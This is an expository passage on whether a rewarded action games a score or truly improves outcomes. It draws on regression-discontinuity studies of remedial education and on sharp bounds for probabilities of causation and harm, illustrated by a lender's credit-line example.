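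Extra borrowing may carry someone through a few months without work, so it isn't harmful in itself. Bord and colleagues build a model with ordinary consumers and consumers who have trouble with self-control. When they simulate a ban on credit limit increases for long-term debtors, the ordinary consumers lose a little and the others gain a lot. The model assumes that these two types exist, rather than inferring them from the data, and that the bank can't tell them apart.

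## Evidence from education: who gains from remedial courses

The credit builder loan harmed one group of borrowers, and its trial couldn't show that it made anyone better at repaying. Researchers have found that remedial courses can do harm too, but they have also found some large benefits.

Remedial courses, also called developmental courses, teach material below college level. The score is whatever a selector sees on a transcript, such as a completed course or a grade average. The target outcome is skill, but skill is hard to observe, so researchers usually look at whether students pass later courses or earn a degree. A remedial course can raise the score without teaching anything. *Does Remediation Work for All Students?* (Boatman and Long, 2010) reports that in Tennessee these courses typically counted toward a student's grade average but rarely toward graduation.

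### Students on either side of a cutoff

Students who take remedial courses graduate less often than other students, but they were also less prepared to begin with. To separate the effect of the courses from the effect of weaker preparation, most researchers use regression discontinuity, which relies on the cutoff in a placement test. In Tennessee in 2000, a student who scored 50 on the algebra test went into college-level math, and one who scored 49 went into developmental algebra. A one-point difference in score means little difference in ability, so students just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly alike apart from the course they take.

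If $T$ is the test score and $c$ is the cutoff, the estimate is

$$\lim_{t \uparrow c} E[Y \mid T = t] \;-\; \lim_{t \downarrow c} E[Y \mid T = t],$$

the average outcome just below the cutoff minus the average just above it. Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez (2012), in *Development, Discouragement, or Diversion?*, connect this to potential outcomes. If only the placement changes at the cutoff, the estimate equals $E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid T = c]$, where Y(1) is a student's outcome if the college places her in remediation. This is a subgroup average effect for students who score right at the cutoff, and it may not hold for someone who scores 20.

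Some students don't take the course that the test assigns them. In Tennessee, about 88% of students just below the top math cutoff took their assigned course. Boatman and Long therefore scale up the gap in outcomes, much as we did with the effect of the loan offer, to estimate the effect on students who took the course because of their placement.

Comparing students just above and just below a cutoff doesn't work if they can choose their side. At Tennessee's cutoff between two developmental algebra courses, 45% of the students just above had started at a four-year college, compared with 28% of those just below. Boatman and Long suspect that something other than the test was sorting students there, and warn against relying on the result from that cutoff.

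### Several levels of remediation in Tennessee

Tennessee had several levels of remedial courses, so Boatman and Long could compare students with different levels of preparation. The high cutoff separated college-level courses from developmental ones, and the low cutoff separated developmental courses from the most basic ones. The table shows the effect of taking the easier of the two courses at each cutoff, with standard errors in parentheses.

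| Subject and cutoff | College-level credits after three years | Degree or certificate within six years (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Math, high | −6.4 (2.6) | −23 (13) |
| Math, low | −3.0 (1.6) | −12 (10) |
| Reading, high | −7.4 (1.6) | −13 (9) |
| Reading, low | −4.6 (2.6) | −24 (18) |
| Writing, high | −5.2 (1.9) | +10 (11) |
| Writing, low | −0.4 (2.5) | +31 (16) |

Boatman and Long conclude that remediation does the most harm to students who barely need it, and that it harms weaker students less and sometimes helps them. Near the high math cutoff, developmental algebra reduced the credits students earned by about two college courses' worth. By contrast, the most basic writing course raised the share of students who earned a degree or certificate by an estimated 31 percentage points.

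The evidence for a difference between stronger and weaker students is limited. The gap in credits between the two cutoffs is not statistically significant in any single subject. Averaged over the three subjects, students near the low cutoff did better by 3.7 credits, with a standard error of about 1.8 if we treat the samples as independent, so the difference is probably more than chance. For degrees, the average gap is 7 points with a standard error of 11, and the gap is reversed in reading.

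The two cutoffs also compare different courses. Students near the high cutoff who avoid the easier course take a college-level course, but those near the low cutoff take another remedial course. Keeping weaker students out of college-level math might harm them as much as it harms stronger students, and results at the low cutoff wouldn't show it.

In the earlier made-up example, a remedial course added 10 points to everyone's readiness, and the student just short of the passing mark gained the most. But in Tennessee, the students just short of the math cutoff seem to have lost the most. The example left out the time a remedial course takes.

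*Assessing the Heterogeneous Effects of Remedial Education* (Aucejo and El Khoury, 2025) found a much sharper contrast at a large US public university with several levels of remedial math. Among students with weaker math skills in math-intensive majors, remediation raised the graduation rate by 22.5 percentage points. Students with stronger math backgrounds who took advanced remedial classes were no more likely to graduate. Weaker students in math-intensive majors presumably can't finish without the math, so the course may have removed their main obstacle to a degree.

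The course raised the weaker students' graduation rate by an average of 22.5 percentage points, so it must have enabled at least 22 in every hundred of them to graduate. The average gain for the stronger students was zero, so the course may have enabled none of them to graduate.

The teaching method mattered too. An adaptive learning program raised the passing rate in remedial math by 9.5 points and the chance of graduating within five years by 4.5 points. Anyone labeling "taking remedial math" as gaming or improvement would need to specify how the course was taught.

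### Courses that replace other courses

Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez consider whether remediation develops students' skills, discourages them by suggesting that they don't belong in college, or simply diverts them from college-level courses. In data on about 100,000 students in a large urban community college system, they find mostly diversion.

Compared with similar students just above the cutoff, students whom the colleges assigned to remedial math were 27 percentage points more likely to take it and 8 points less likely to take college-level math. They were no more likely to drop out. But they were also no more likely to pass a proficiency exam that the college system required for a degree, so there is no sign that they learned more.

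Some students assigned to remedial courses probably didn't need them. Assignment to remedial math reduced the share of students who took college-level math by 8 percentage points, and the share who earned a B or better in it by 2 points. If that 2-point drop came entirely from students who no longer took college-level math, about a quarter of them would have earned at least a B. In reading, the figure was up to 70%.

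Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez also compared students with different levels of preparation at the *same* cutoff, which avoids the problem of comparing two cutoffs with different alternatives. They could do this because placement tests are noisy, so students with the same test score can have very different high school records. They used those records to predict each student's risk of dropping out, then estimated effects separately for students with different levels of risk. Diversion was greatest for the students least at risk, and no risk group benefited. Students in one unusual group, who had passed a hard writing test but narrowly failed an easier reading test, were clearly harmed, becoming 8 percentage points more likely to drop out.

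These results are close to the averages in *What Happens to Students Placed Into Developmental Education?* (Valentine, Konstantopoulos and Goldrick-Rab, 2017), a meta-analysis of regression discontinuity studies covering well over 100,000 students. Placement in a developmental course reduced students' chance of ever passing the college-level course by about 8 percentage points and their chance of earning a degree or certificate by 1.5 points. They also earned two to three fewer college credits. Among students who completed the college-level course, grades were about the same whether or not they had been placed in a developmental course.

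The effects on degrees varied so little between studies that chance could explain the differences. But these effects are averages for students near a cutoff, so some of those students could still have gained a lot while others lost a lot.

Some of the early evidence was positive. Bettinger and Long (2005), in *Addressing the Needs of Under-Prepared Students in Higher Education*, used the fact that students tend to attend a nearby college and that colleges set different placement rules. They found that students in remediation were more likely to stay in college and finish a bachelor's degree than similar students whose colleges didn't require it. Their comparison covers students whose placement depended on which college they attended, a wider range than the students at one cutoff.

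### Higher reading scores and fewer degrees

High school remediation can raise test scores and still worsen a later outcome. Florida required students who scored below the proficient level on its English test to take a remedial course alongside regular English. *The Effects of High School Remediation on Long-Run Educational Attainment* (Özek, 2025) compares students on either side of that cutoff. In tenth grade, the remedial course raised reading scores by 6.5% of a standard deviation and the chance of passing the state's required test on the first try by nearly 4 percentage points. But taking a remedial course in ninth or tenth grade lowered the chance of earning any college degree by 5 to 6 percentage points.

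Whether the course counts as improvement depends on the target outcome. Özek found that, on average, the course improved students' reading skill, if the test measures it well, but lowered their chances of earning a college degree.

Özek estimates that tracking caused nearly half of the harm. Students with a remedial schedule took fewer advanced courses, even in subjects other than English. They also spent about 300 more minutes a week on English and 250 fewer on electives.

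The harm fell on students who had once been proficient and had only recently started to struggle. FutureEd's *Does High School Remediation Improve Postsecondary Outcomes?*, a summary of Özek's study, reports no harm to the college outcomes of students who had the lowest reading scores two years earlier, and some of them became more likely to finish high school and enroll in college.

This is stronger evidence that preparation matters than the contrast between Tennessee's cutoffs, because the students had similar current scores and the same remedial requirement. But higher-performing students had more to lose from remediation, which reduced their likelihood of taking college-level courses in high school by about 9%, compared with only 2% for lower-performing students.

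### Support alongside a college course

Many colleges have replaced stand-alone remediation with corequisite courses, in which students go straight into the college-level course and take a support class at the same time. In *Does Corequisite Remediation Work for Everyone?*, Ran and Lee (2025) studied this change in Tennessee's community colleges using data from 2010 to 2020. They found that students at every level below the cutoff became more likely to complete college-level courses.

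In math, students with higher placement scores gained more. This may be because, as Ran told FutureEd, everyone now gets the same amount of support, whether they are one point below the cutoff or ten. But in English, students with lower scores gained more.

The English result is hard to reconcile with Boatman and Long's finding that the weakest writers did better with more remediation. This may be partly because the studies measured different outcomes. Boatman and Long found more degrees, while Ran and Lee found more completed courses. After the change to corequisites, students who needed remediation also became more likely to drop out, and those with the lowest scores earned fewer short-term certificates. Completing a first course may therefore be a poor predictor of whether a student finishes a program.

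The newest results from Kentucky also favor less remediation for weak students in English. *New Kentucky research complicates the corequisite course consensus in higher education* (Xu and Backes, 2026) describes a study of about 43,000 students who entered the state's community and technical colleges between 2019 and 2024. Kentucky gave corequisite support to a middle tier of students and required the least prepared to take a separate remedial course first. In English, corequisite support raised the middle tier's first-year passing rate by about 5 percentage points. The extra course for the bottom tier reduced first-year enrollment in college English by 6 points.

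In math, neither kind of support raised passing rates in college algebra. Corequisite placement raised completion of quantitative reasoning, a less demanding math course, by 2 points, but this seems to come largely from students switching out of algebra. A selector who counts any completed college math course would see better transcripts, though the students might know no more math. Xu and Backes note that switching can be sensible for someone whose program doesn't need algebra.

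Studies disagree about who benefits partly because the students would otherwise have taken different courses. *The Access–Enrollment Disconnect in Corequisite Math Reform* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) examined a Virginia community college that placed students by their high school grade average. Among students with averages near 2.0, who would otherwise have been placed in stand-alone remediation, corequisite placement raised completion of college-level math within a year by 17 percentage points. Among students near 3.0, who would otherwise have been placed in college-level math without support, it reduced enrollment by 12 percentage points and had no detectable effect on completion.

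Weaker and stronger students had different alternatives to corequisites, and only the weaker students' alternative kept them out of college-level math. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that corequisites help weaker students and not stronger ones. Results conflict even when the alternative is no support. Xu and Backes cite a Tennessee study in which corequisite support made students 16 points less likely to pass college algebra, and a Texas study in which it made them 12 points more likely to pass college math.

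### Students who choose the course

These studies give good reason to think that remedial courses affect better- and worse-prepared students differently, though they disagree about who gains. They are much weaker evidence about gaming, because a college or a state placed the students in the courses. Regression discontinuity mostly leaves out students who choose to enroll to impress a selector. If such a student would take the course whatever her test score, crossing the cutoff doesn't change whether she takes it, so the estimate doesn't include the course's effect on her.

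There were also very few such students. In Tennessee, less than 1% of those who scored above the top math cutoff took developmental algebra.

The more obvious strategy was to avoid remediation. Valentine and colleagues point out that, where colleges allow retests, students who score in the developmental range are much more likely to take one. In Virginia, students reported their own high school grades, so anyone who knew about the 3.0 cutoff could have avoided the support class by rounding up.

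Many students seem to have understood too little about the system to exploit it. One told Li and colleagues that they learned what the support class was only after looking for a professor on a review website. More than a third of students didn't take the math course the college recommended, and over half of those took no math at all.

Students who choose a remedial course for the sake of their transcript could gain more than the students in these studies if they pick a course they need, or less if they pick one they can already pass. When remedial grades count toward a grade average, the students with the least to learn from a course are the most tempted to take it for an easy A. Different students may also start to take the course once a selector rewards it.

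### What we would need to measure

Suppose a university gives transfer applicants extra points for completing a remedial math course, and a student enrolls. To call her enrollment gaming, the university would need to know whether she would have enrolled without the points and whether the course improved her math skill.

Skill is hard to measure. A degree is a poor measure of it because a student can learn a lot of math and then leave college for lack of money. Grades in the next math course are available only for students who take it. Boatman and Long found that students from the most basic writing course earned about half a grade point more in their first college-level writing course, but they warn that the students who reached that course may have been the most persistent ones.

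Scott-Clayton and Rodriguez avoid this problem by counting everyone who never took the college-level course as not having earned a B. That keeps the comparison fair but mixes up learning with enrollment, which is why Valentine and colleagues left those results out of their meta-analysis. The proficiency exam measures skill more directly, but only 17% of the students in the math analysis took it. To find out who had learned something, a university would have to give everyone the same exam, including students who dropped out.

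Testing students before and after the course wouldn't be enough either, because they might have learned as much in whatever they would have taken instead. To estimate the effect on students who want the points, the university could ask applicants about their plans, announce the reward, and then hold a lottery for places among those who had not planned to enroll but now wanted to. A year later, it would test the winners and the losers. If the two groups did equally well, the course would have added nothing to these students' skill on average, though it might have helped some of them.

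## Whether data can show who is gaming

Suppose a university runs such a lottery with thousands of students, measures their skill perfectly, and finds that the winners and losers do equally well. It still can't tell whether the course had no effect on anyone or helped half the students and set the other half back. Adding more students wouldn't settle it, because the university sees how each student does either with the course or without it, never both.

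### What a perfect experiment leaves open

We can work out exactly how much remains open. Say a lender gives credit lines at random to so many applicants that sampling error disappears. It learns the repayment rate without the line, $p_0$, and the rate with it, $p_1$. Let $a$ be the share of applicants whom the line improves, $h$ the share whom it harms, $r$ the share who always repay and $n$ the share who never do. Then

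$$p_1 = a + r, \qquad p_0 = h + r,$$

because the always-repayers repay either way, the improved repay only with the line, and the harmed repay only without it. Subtracting gives $a - h = p_1 - p_0$. The trial therefore fixes the average effect, which is the gap between $a$ and $h$, but both shares can rise together as long as $r$ falls to match.

They can't rise forever, because no share can be negative. If $r$ were larger than $p_0$ or $p_1$, then $h$ or $a$ would drop below zero. And since the four shares add up to 1, $n = 1 - p_0 - p_1 + r$, so $r$ has to be at least $p_0 + p_1 - 1$. Putting the largest and smallest possible $r$ into the equations gives

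$$\max(0,\, p_1 - p_0) \le a \le \min(p_1,\, 1 - p_0),$$

$$\max(0,\, p_0 - p_1) \le h \le \min(p_0,\, 1 - p_1).$$

For the hundred applicants, $p_0$ is 0.5 and $p_1$ is 0.6. These rates fit a population with 10 people improved, 90 unaffected and nobody harmed, but they fit equally well with 50 improved, 10 unaffected and 40 harmed. So by the individual definition, anywhere from 10 to 90 of the hundred could have gamed.

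*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, first published in 2000) derives these bounds and shows that they are sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without more data or assumptions. It calls $a$ the probability of necessity and sufficiency. For judging one person, the paper's probability of necessity is more useful, which is the chance that someone who took the action and had the outcome would not have had that outcome without the action. In the example, 60 applicants repay with the line, and between 10 and 50 of them do so because of it. If we pick one of the 60 at random, the chance that she repaid because of the line is between 17% and 83%.

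So far we have counted people by whether they actually repay. If we instead use each person's chance of repaying, we learn even less about how many people the line harms. Ten applicants might go from certain default to certain repayment, while the other 90 each start with a 56% chance of repaying and lose a tiny fraction of a percentage point. The repayment rates would still be almost exactly 50% and 60%, but 90 people would be slightly worse off.

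### What the applicants' files add

The lender can narrow the bounds if it records whether each applicant has debt. Repayment rises from 20% to 70% among applicants without debt and falls from 80% to 50% among those with it. Each group is half the total, so we can calculate the bounds for each group separately and average them.

| | Improved | Harmed | Unaffected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No debt | 50–70% | 0–20% | 10–50% |
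| Has debt | 0–20% | 30–50% | 30–70% |
| All applicants | 25–45% | 15–35% | 20–60% |
| All applicants, ignoring debt | 10–50% | 0–40% | 10–90% |

The average effect among applicants with debt is −0.30. Since this is $a - h$, the line must harm at least 30% of them, however many it improves. A negative average in any subgroup proves that the action harms somebody in it. If the average is zero, we know only that $a$ and $h$ are equal. For example, if a subgroup's repayment rate is 50% both with and without the line, $a$ and $h$ could both be zero or both be 50%.

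The lender can also say more about particular borrowers. Of those without debt who repay with the line, at least 71% (50/70) would have defaulted without it. Of those with debt who repay, at least 60% would have repaid anyway. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles the risk of an injury, because the exposure then probably caused any given case. By the same "more probable than not" standard, a borrower with debt who repaid has probably gamed, and a borrower without debt who repaid probably hasn't. In the original table, however, the conclusion that a borrower gamed would be wrong for 5 of the 25 borrowers with debt who repaid.

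Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, was early in using such covariates to narrow the bounds. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives sharp bounds on the fraction harmed for any set of observed features $X$. If $p_0(X)$ and $p_1(X)$ are the repayment rates among people with those features, then

$$E\big[\max(0,\; p_0(X) - p_1(X))\big] \;\le\; h \;\le\; E\big[\min(p_0(X),\; 1 - p_1(X))\big].$$

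The lower bound adds up the net losses in the subgroups that lose on average. In our example, that is half the applicants times 0.30, or 0.15. The two bounds meet only if, for practically every set of features, we can predict with certainty what happens with the action or what happens without it, and no lender has data that allows this.

Kallus tried this on data about unemployed people in France. Moving them from private to public job counseling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. The lower bound on the share of people harmed was zero when the analysis ignored personal characteristics, but above zero when it included them, even after allowing for sampling error. The switch would therefore keep some people out of work who would otherwise have found a job, but the data don't identify them. Kallus suggests looking first at subgroups whose average effect isn't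 positive, though some people in them may benefit and some people elsewhere may lose.

Two papers from 2026 extend the theory to actions and outcomes with more than two values, such as credit lines of several sizes. *General Probabilities of Causation with Causal Knowledge* (Shu, Lei and Li, 2026) narrows the bounds using covariates and mediators, which are variables through which the action affects the outcome. For a credit line, a mediator could be how much of it the borrower uses. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) proves that a single formula gives the sharp bounds for any number of values. For discrete variables, we therefore know exactly how far trials and observational records can narrow these probabilities without further assumptions, which is generally to a range rather than a single value.

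### What a causal forest can and cannot find

The range can be very wide in practice. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with about 4,500 pawnshop clients in Mexico City. Some clients received the usual loan, with no payment schedule. Others had to pay in three monthly installments, with a small late fee, and a third group could choose. The installment plan cut the default rate from 44% to 36% and borrowers' costs by 19% on average, yet only 11% of those given the choice took it.

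The default rates alone are consistent with the plan pushing anywhere from none to 36% of borrowers into default. Using costs as a percentage of the loan, DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that the plan left between 4% and 72% of borrowers worse off. The lower figure is above zero even though the average borrower saved money. With a yes-or-no outcome, an average benefit can never prove that anyone was harmed, but costs take many values. At some level of cost, the share of borrowers who paid more than that level was about 4 percentage points higher with the plan, so the plan must have pushed some borrowers above it.

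A stronger assumption gives a single figure instead of a range. If the plan leaves borrowers in the same order from lowest to highest cost, about 90% of them gained. That assumption fails if the plan suits some borrowers much better than others who started with the same costs.

Like Burke and colleagues in their study of the credit builder loan, DiTraglia and colleagues used a causal forest, in this case using borrowers' answers to a survey taken before the trial. Among borrowers who would have declined the plan, only about 1% had answers for which the forest predicted a loss. DiTraglia and colleagues warn against concluding that the other 99% would all have saved money, because the forest predicts only subgroup averages.

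Better survey questions would bring the averages closer to the individual effects, but we can't tell from the forest how close they are. The usual accuracy check can't show this either, because it also compares only averages.

### Assuming that nobody is harmed

The quickest way to narrow the range to a single number is to assume monotonicity, meaning that the action harms nobody, as Shrivastava and colleagues did in their labels. Under this assumption, $a$ equals $p_1 - p_0$, so an ordinary trial gives the exact share improved. For the hundred applicants, it gives 10 improved and 90 gaming, but the real figures are 30 improved, 50 gaming and 20 harmed.

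Economists have often found the assumption reasonable. *Supercompliers* (2022) lists studies that assume education doesn't lower anyone's wages, or that a job training program doesn't lower anyone's chance of employment, and adds that how plausible this is depends on the context. The assumption is easiest to believe when people can ignore the action without being worse off, as with an optional tutoring session. It is hard to believe for a credit line, which adds an obligation and a temptation, or for a required remedial course, which takes up time.

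The monotonicity assumption is false if the average is negative, but it can also be false when the average is positive. *Bayesian inference for a principal stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect* (2018) makes this point about clinical trials and concludes that researchers have to defend monotonicity on substantive grounds. For the hundred applicants, the assumption appears to hold until the lender records debt.

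Weaker assumptions may be easier to defend. *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* (2026) describes one that allows limited harm. If we are confident that the line harms at most 5% of applicants, then it improves between 10% and 15% of them. Another assumption, positive dependence, means here that people who would repay without the line are at least as likely as other people to repay with it. That is plausible if reliable people tend to stay reliable. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) finds that even this assumption can narrow the bounds substantially.

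If the two outcomes are positively dependent, the share who always repay is at least $p_0 p_1$, its value if the outcomes were independent. Applying this bound within each debt group narrows the share improved to 25–33%, the share harmed to 15–23% and the share gaming to 44–60%. The true figures of 30%, 20% and 50% fall within these ranges, but no trial could have confirmed that the outcomes were positively dependent.

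### A little more evidence about the people in the trial

An experiment can give some evidence about more than the average effect. Christy and Kowalski (2024), in *Counting Defiers*, imagine a doctor who offers three of her six smoking patients, chosen at random, a payment for quitting. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the other three. She could have picked the three patients in 20 ways. If the payment helps two patients, harms none and makes no difference to four (two who always quit and two who never do), then 8 of the 20 ways produce the result she saw. If it helps four and harms two, 12 of the 20 do. The second mix is therefore a somewhat better explanation, although both give the same average effect.

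This evidence is weak, as Christy and Kowalski emphasize. In a trial with 612 pregnant smokers, 23% quit with a payment and 8% without. The best-fitting mix had nobody harmed, but their 95% range went up to 71 women harmed, or 12%. Harm is plausible here because a payment can weaken a person's own reasons for quitting. The evidence also covers only these 612 women, so the earlier bounds still apply to the wider population. *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (2025) points out the basic difficulty, which is that each mix produces its own pattern of results over all the possible random assignments, but researchers see only one assignment.

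### Adding what people choose for themselves

Records of what people do when nobody assigns the action can narrow the bounds further. If the line harms nobody, the repayment rate when people choose for themselves must fall between $p_0$ and $p_1$. Suppose that 80 of the hundred applicants repay when they choose for themselves, compared with 60 when everyone has a line and 50 when nobody does. Then at least 20 of them must be people who repay only without a line and did not open one, and at least 30 must repay only with one. Tian and Pearl derive this test, and Mueller and Pearl show in *Monotonicity* which combinations of data refute monotonicity, which establish it and which leave it open.

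Combining experimental and observational data occasionally settles an individual case. In an invented lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, a drug trial finds 16 deaths per thousand people with the drug and 14 without. Outside the trial, half of 2,000 patients choose the drug. Two of the thousand who take it die, as do 28 of the thousand who don't. The trial implies that 28 of the 2,000 (14 per thousand) would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and the people who didn't take it account for all 28. None of the people who took it would have died without it, so the drug killed the two who died after taking it. The trial alone would show only that the drug caused at least an eighth of the deaths among people who received it.

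Strategic responses make this kind of evidence harder to get. All hundred applicants opened a credit line once they learned that it would raise their score, so the repayment rate under free choice is 60%, the same as in the trial. The lender learns nothing new from this. The lender would need records from before the score rewarded credit lines, when people opened them for other reasons.

Dawid and Senn add that the trial and the records have to cover the same kind of people, which is rare. They cite an arthritis study made up of two nearly identical trials. The patients in the two trials differed at the start, and their results differed even on the same drug.

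### Watching one person for longer

A lender can learn only a little about a borrower's own chances of repaying from sixty monthly payments, some with her credit line open and some with it closed. Suppose she pays on time in 80% of months with the line open and 60% of months with it closed. After 30 months of each, the estimated difference of 20 points has a standard error of about 12 points, so we could barely tell it from zero. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 750 months of each, or 125 years in total.

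The borrower also has to stay the same in the meantime. Tian and Pearl warn that this assumption suits machines and patients better than economic life, where outside shocks keep changing people's circumstances. Debt she runs up while the line is open also affects her payments after it closes. The problem is worse for students, because nobody can take a first algebra course twice.

Even under good conditions, a person's own data may not be the best guide to her. Dawid and Senn describe a study that gave each volunteer two versions of a drug, twice each. Researchers could estimate how each volunteer absorbed one version compared with the other, but the average over all volunteers was a better guide than the individual estimates.

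### Whether effects that nobody can observe should count

Dawid and Senn, who think that individual effects should play no part in decisions, give the example of a treatment that raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49%. In a version they take from Mueller and Pearl, records of what men choose for themselves happen to narrow the bounds on how many men the treatment helps and harms to exact figures. It cures 49% who wouldn't otherwise recover and harms 21% who would. A doctor who insists on three times as much benefit as harm would withhold it from men, leaving their recovery rate at 21% instead of 49%. The trial results for women are identical, but their choices imply that the treatment harms none of them, so the same doctor would treat them all. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how the decision about the men could be ethical.

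Comparing options by counting the people harmed can also produce a cycle. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a made-up example with three options for tuberculosis patients. Strong antibiotics do better than giving no treatment for at least half the patients, and weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half. But giving no treatment does better than weak antibiotics for at least two-thirds. A doctor who switches whenever a new option helps at least as many people as it harms could keep switching forever. Ranking the options by their average results can't produce a cycle.

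*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) replies that giving extra weight to harm is coherent if we define our preferences over everything that could happen to a person under every option. The circles can appear when we compare options by their realized outcomes and let the ranking depend on which options are available. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki also think our reaction depends on the case. Suppose cash bail prevents a new arrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. Bail lowers the arrest rate, but a judge could reasonably put more weight on the harm the state causes.

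*Russian roulette* argues against counting harms that come from pure luck, but accepts counting harms when the differences between people are real. It gives the example of two snakebite antidotes that each fail in people with a different genetic condition, so switching antidotes sacrifices one set of people to save another. The borrowers who overspend whenever they have credit are more like the snakebite patients than the roulette players.

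Koch and colleagues concede that data can't determine the exact value of a policy if we weight harms more heavily than benefits. But bounds on that value are sometimes enough to judge the policy. If a default that the line causes counts twice as much as one it prevents, the net benefit per hundred applicants is $a - 2h$. The trial alone puts this between −40 + 10 = −30 and +10, so it doesn't settle whether to give everyone a line. With debt on file, the net benefit is between −25 and −5, so giving everyone a line is a bad idea whatever the exact mix.

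Critics of counterfactuals can accept some of this evidence too. The lower bound on harm uses only subgroup averages, and a fall in repayment among applicants with debt is a reason for concern whatever one thinks of counterfactuals. Accusing applicants of gaming requires more evidence, because a lender that takes points away from all hundred of them for having "gamed" is making a claim about each one. Even with a perfect trial and full records of debt, the lender can show only that the claim is true of between 20 and 60 of them.

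## What a designer can do when effects are mixed

The lender can't tell which of the hundred applicants gamed, but it still has to decide whether a new credit line should earn points. It could give points to everyone who opens one, or only to those without debt. Suppose for now that nobody opens a line unless it earns them points.

| | Reward for everyone | Reward only without debt |
| --- | --- | --- |
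| Average effect, all 100 applicants | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Average effect, no debt | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Average effect, has debt | −0.30 | 0 |
| Share of all applicants harmed | 20% | 0% |
| Share of responders improved | 30% | 50% |

The restricted reward turns 25 defaults into repayments and causes no new defaults. But 5 applicants with debt, who would have repaid because of the line, default without it. A lender that requires only a positive average effect would accept either reward.

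### Criteria beyond the average

A stricter lender could require a positive average effect in every subgroup it can observe. This would rule out even the restricted reward, because applicants with debt don't respond to it and their average effect is zero. It would be more sensible to require that no subgroup lose on average and that at least one gain. The lender can check this with an ordinary trial, which is a big advantage. But if it doesn't record debt, the reward for everyone passes even though it causes 20 new defaults. And if it records many traits, it will have so many small subgroups that some will show a loss by chance.

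A cap on the share harmed is about individuals rather than subgroups. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, require that

$$P\big(Y(\pi(X)) < Y(0)\big) \le \alpha,$$

where $\pi(X)$ is 1 if the rule gives the action to people with features $X$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable share, such as 5%. The reward for everyone fails a 5% cap and the restricted reward passes.

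The lender can't see the true shares, though. With debt on file, a perfect trial shows only that the restricted reward harms between 0 and 10% of all applicants, so the lender could be sure of meeting a 10% cap but not a 5% one. Jin and Egami's method uses the outcomes observed in each arm of a trial. The line can't have harmed a borrower who repaid with it, or one who defaulted without it. Roughly, the method treats the remaining borrowers as possible victims and gives the action to a new person only if the evidence against harm is strong enough. For randomized experiments with yes-or-no outcomes, the cap holds at any sample size and without a model of the outcomes. But new people have to come from the same population as the trial, and publishing the reward makes that doubtful because it changes who takes the action and what their files look like.

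The cap also measures harm as a share of everyone, not of the people who act. If only 10 in every 100 applicants had debt, the line would harm about 4 in every 100 applicants. That is within a 5% cap, although the average effect in the subgroup is still −0.30. The subgroup criterion would detect this, so using both makes sense.

*Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (2026) stresses that whether a rule harms anyone also depends on what the rule is compared with. Suppose the lender already rewards the line for everyone and switches to the restricted reward. The new rule harms nobody compared with having no reward. But compared with rewarding everyone, it saves 20 people from default and causes 5 others to default, so it would fail a strict "no harm" test.

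The share of responders who improve is the most direct measure of how much gaming a reward produces, but it is better for describing a reward than for choosing one. If the lender has debt on file, it can place this share between 50% and 70% for the restricted reward. The share ignores harm, so a reward that improves 30 people and harms 20 scores the same as one that improves 30 and neither improves nor harms the other 20 who respond. It also counts reliable borrowers against the reward, though their points cost the lender nothing. A reward so small that only one person responds, and improves, would score 100%.

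### Who acts once the score pays for it

Some people would open a credit line without any reward, and they may be the people it helps. Suppose the 30 applicants whom the line improves know who they are and open one for their own reasons. The average effect among people with a line is then +1. All 30 repay, compared with 50 of the other 70 applicants (71%). The lender notices the difference, confirms that the line causes these people to repay, and adds having a line to the formula.

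The other 70 then open lines too. The average effect among people with a line drops to +0.10, and having one no longer distinguishes anybody. A causal feature has lost most of its value, even though all hundred lines are real and the effect on each person has not changed.

The reward has made things worse. The number of applicants who repay has fallen from 80 to 60, because the 70 newcomers include 20 people whom the line harms and nobody whom it improves. The +0.10 figure is no longer the right comparison, because it compares the present with a world in which nobody has a line.

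Economists call this pattern selection on gains. Heckman, Urzua and Vytlacil, in *Understanding Instrumental Variables in Models with Essential Heterogeneity*, use the term "essential heterogeneity" for cases where effects differ and people choose with at least some knowledge of their own. Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010), in *Estimating Marginal Returns to Education*, measure what a policy does in such cases by its effect per additional person who takes part:

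$$\frac{E[Y^*] - E[Y]}{E[S^*] - E[S]}.$$

Here $S$ is 1 for people who take the action and 0 for everyone else, and the stars mark values under the new policy. For the credit line, the ratio is (0.60 − 0.80)/(1.00 − 0.30), or about −0.29.

Carneiro and colleagues applied this idea to college, using data on 1,747 white American men. Each year of college raised wages by roughly 10%, according to a conventional estimate. But if a policy raised everyone's chance of attending by the same small proportion, the people it drew in would gain only about 1.5% per year of college. In a simpler version of the model, average returns per year of college ranged from 28.8% for the men most inclined to attend down to -15.6% for those least inclined.

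The evidence that these men decided whether to attend college partly on how much they stood to gain is fairly good but not overwhelming. The p-values in the main test ranged from 0.035 to 0.122, depending on how flexible the model was. The estimates also assume that distance to a college, tuition and local job conditions in a man's teens affected his later wages only by changing whether he attended. They don't account for how an influx of graduates would affect wages.

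Burke and colleagues found no clear sign of the same pattern in their trial of the credit builder loan. Among people who opened the loan, its predicted effect on scores was −1.3 points in one arm and −2.3 in the other, close to the average for everyone. These predictions use only observed features, so they could miss people who knew something about themselves that wasn't in the data. Still, many borrowers with installment debt opened a loan that was likely to hurt them. Burke and colleagues suggest that such borrowers may be overconfident or may think too little about future months when cash is short.

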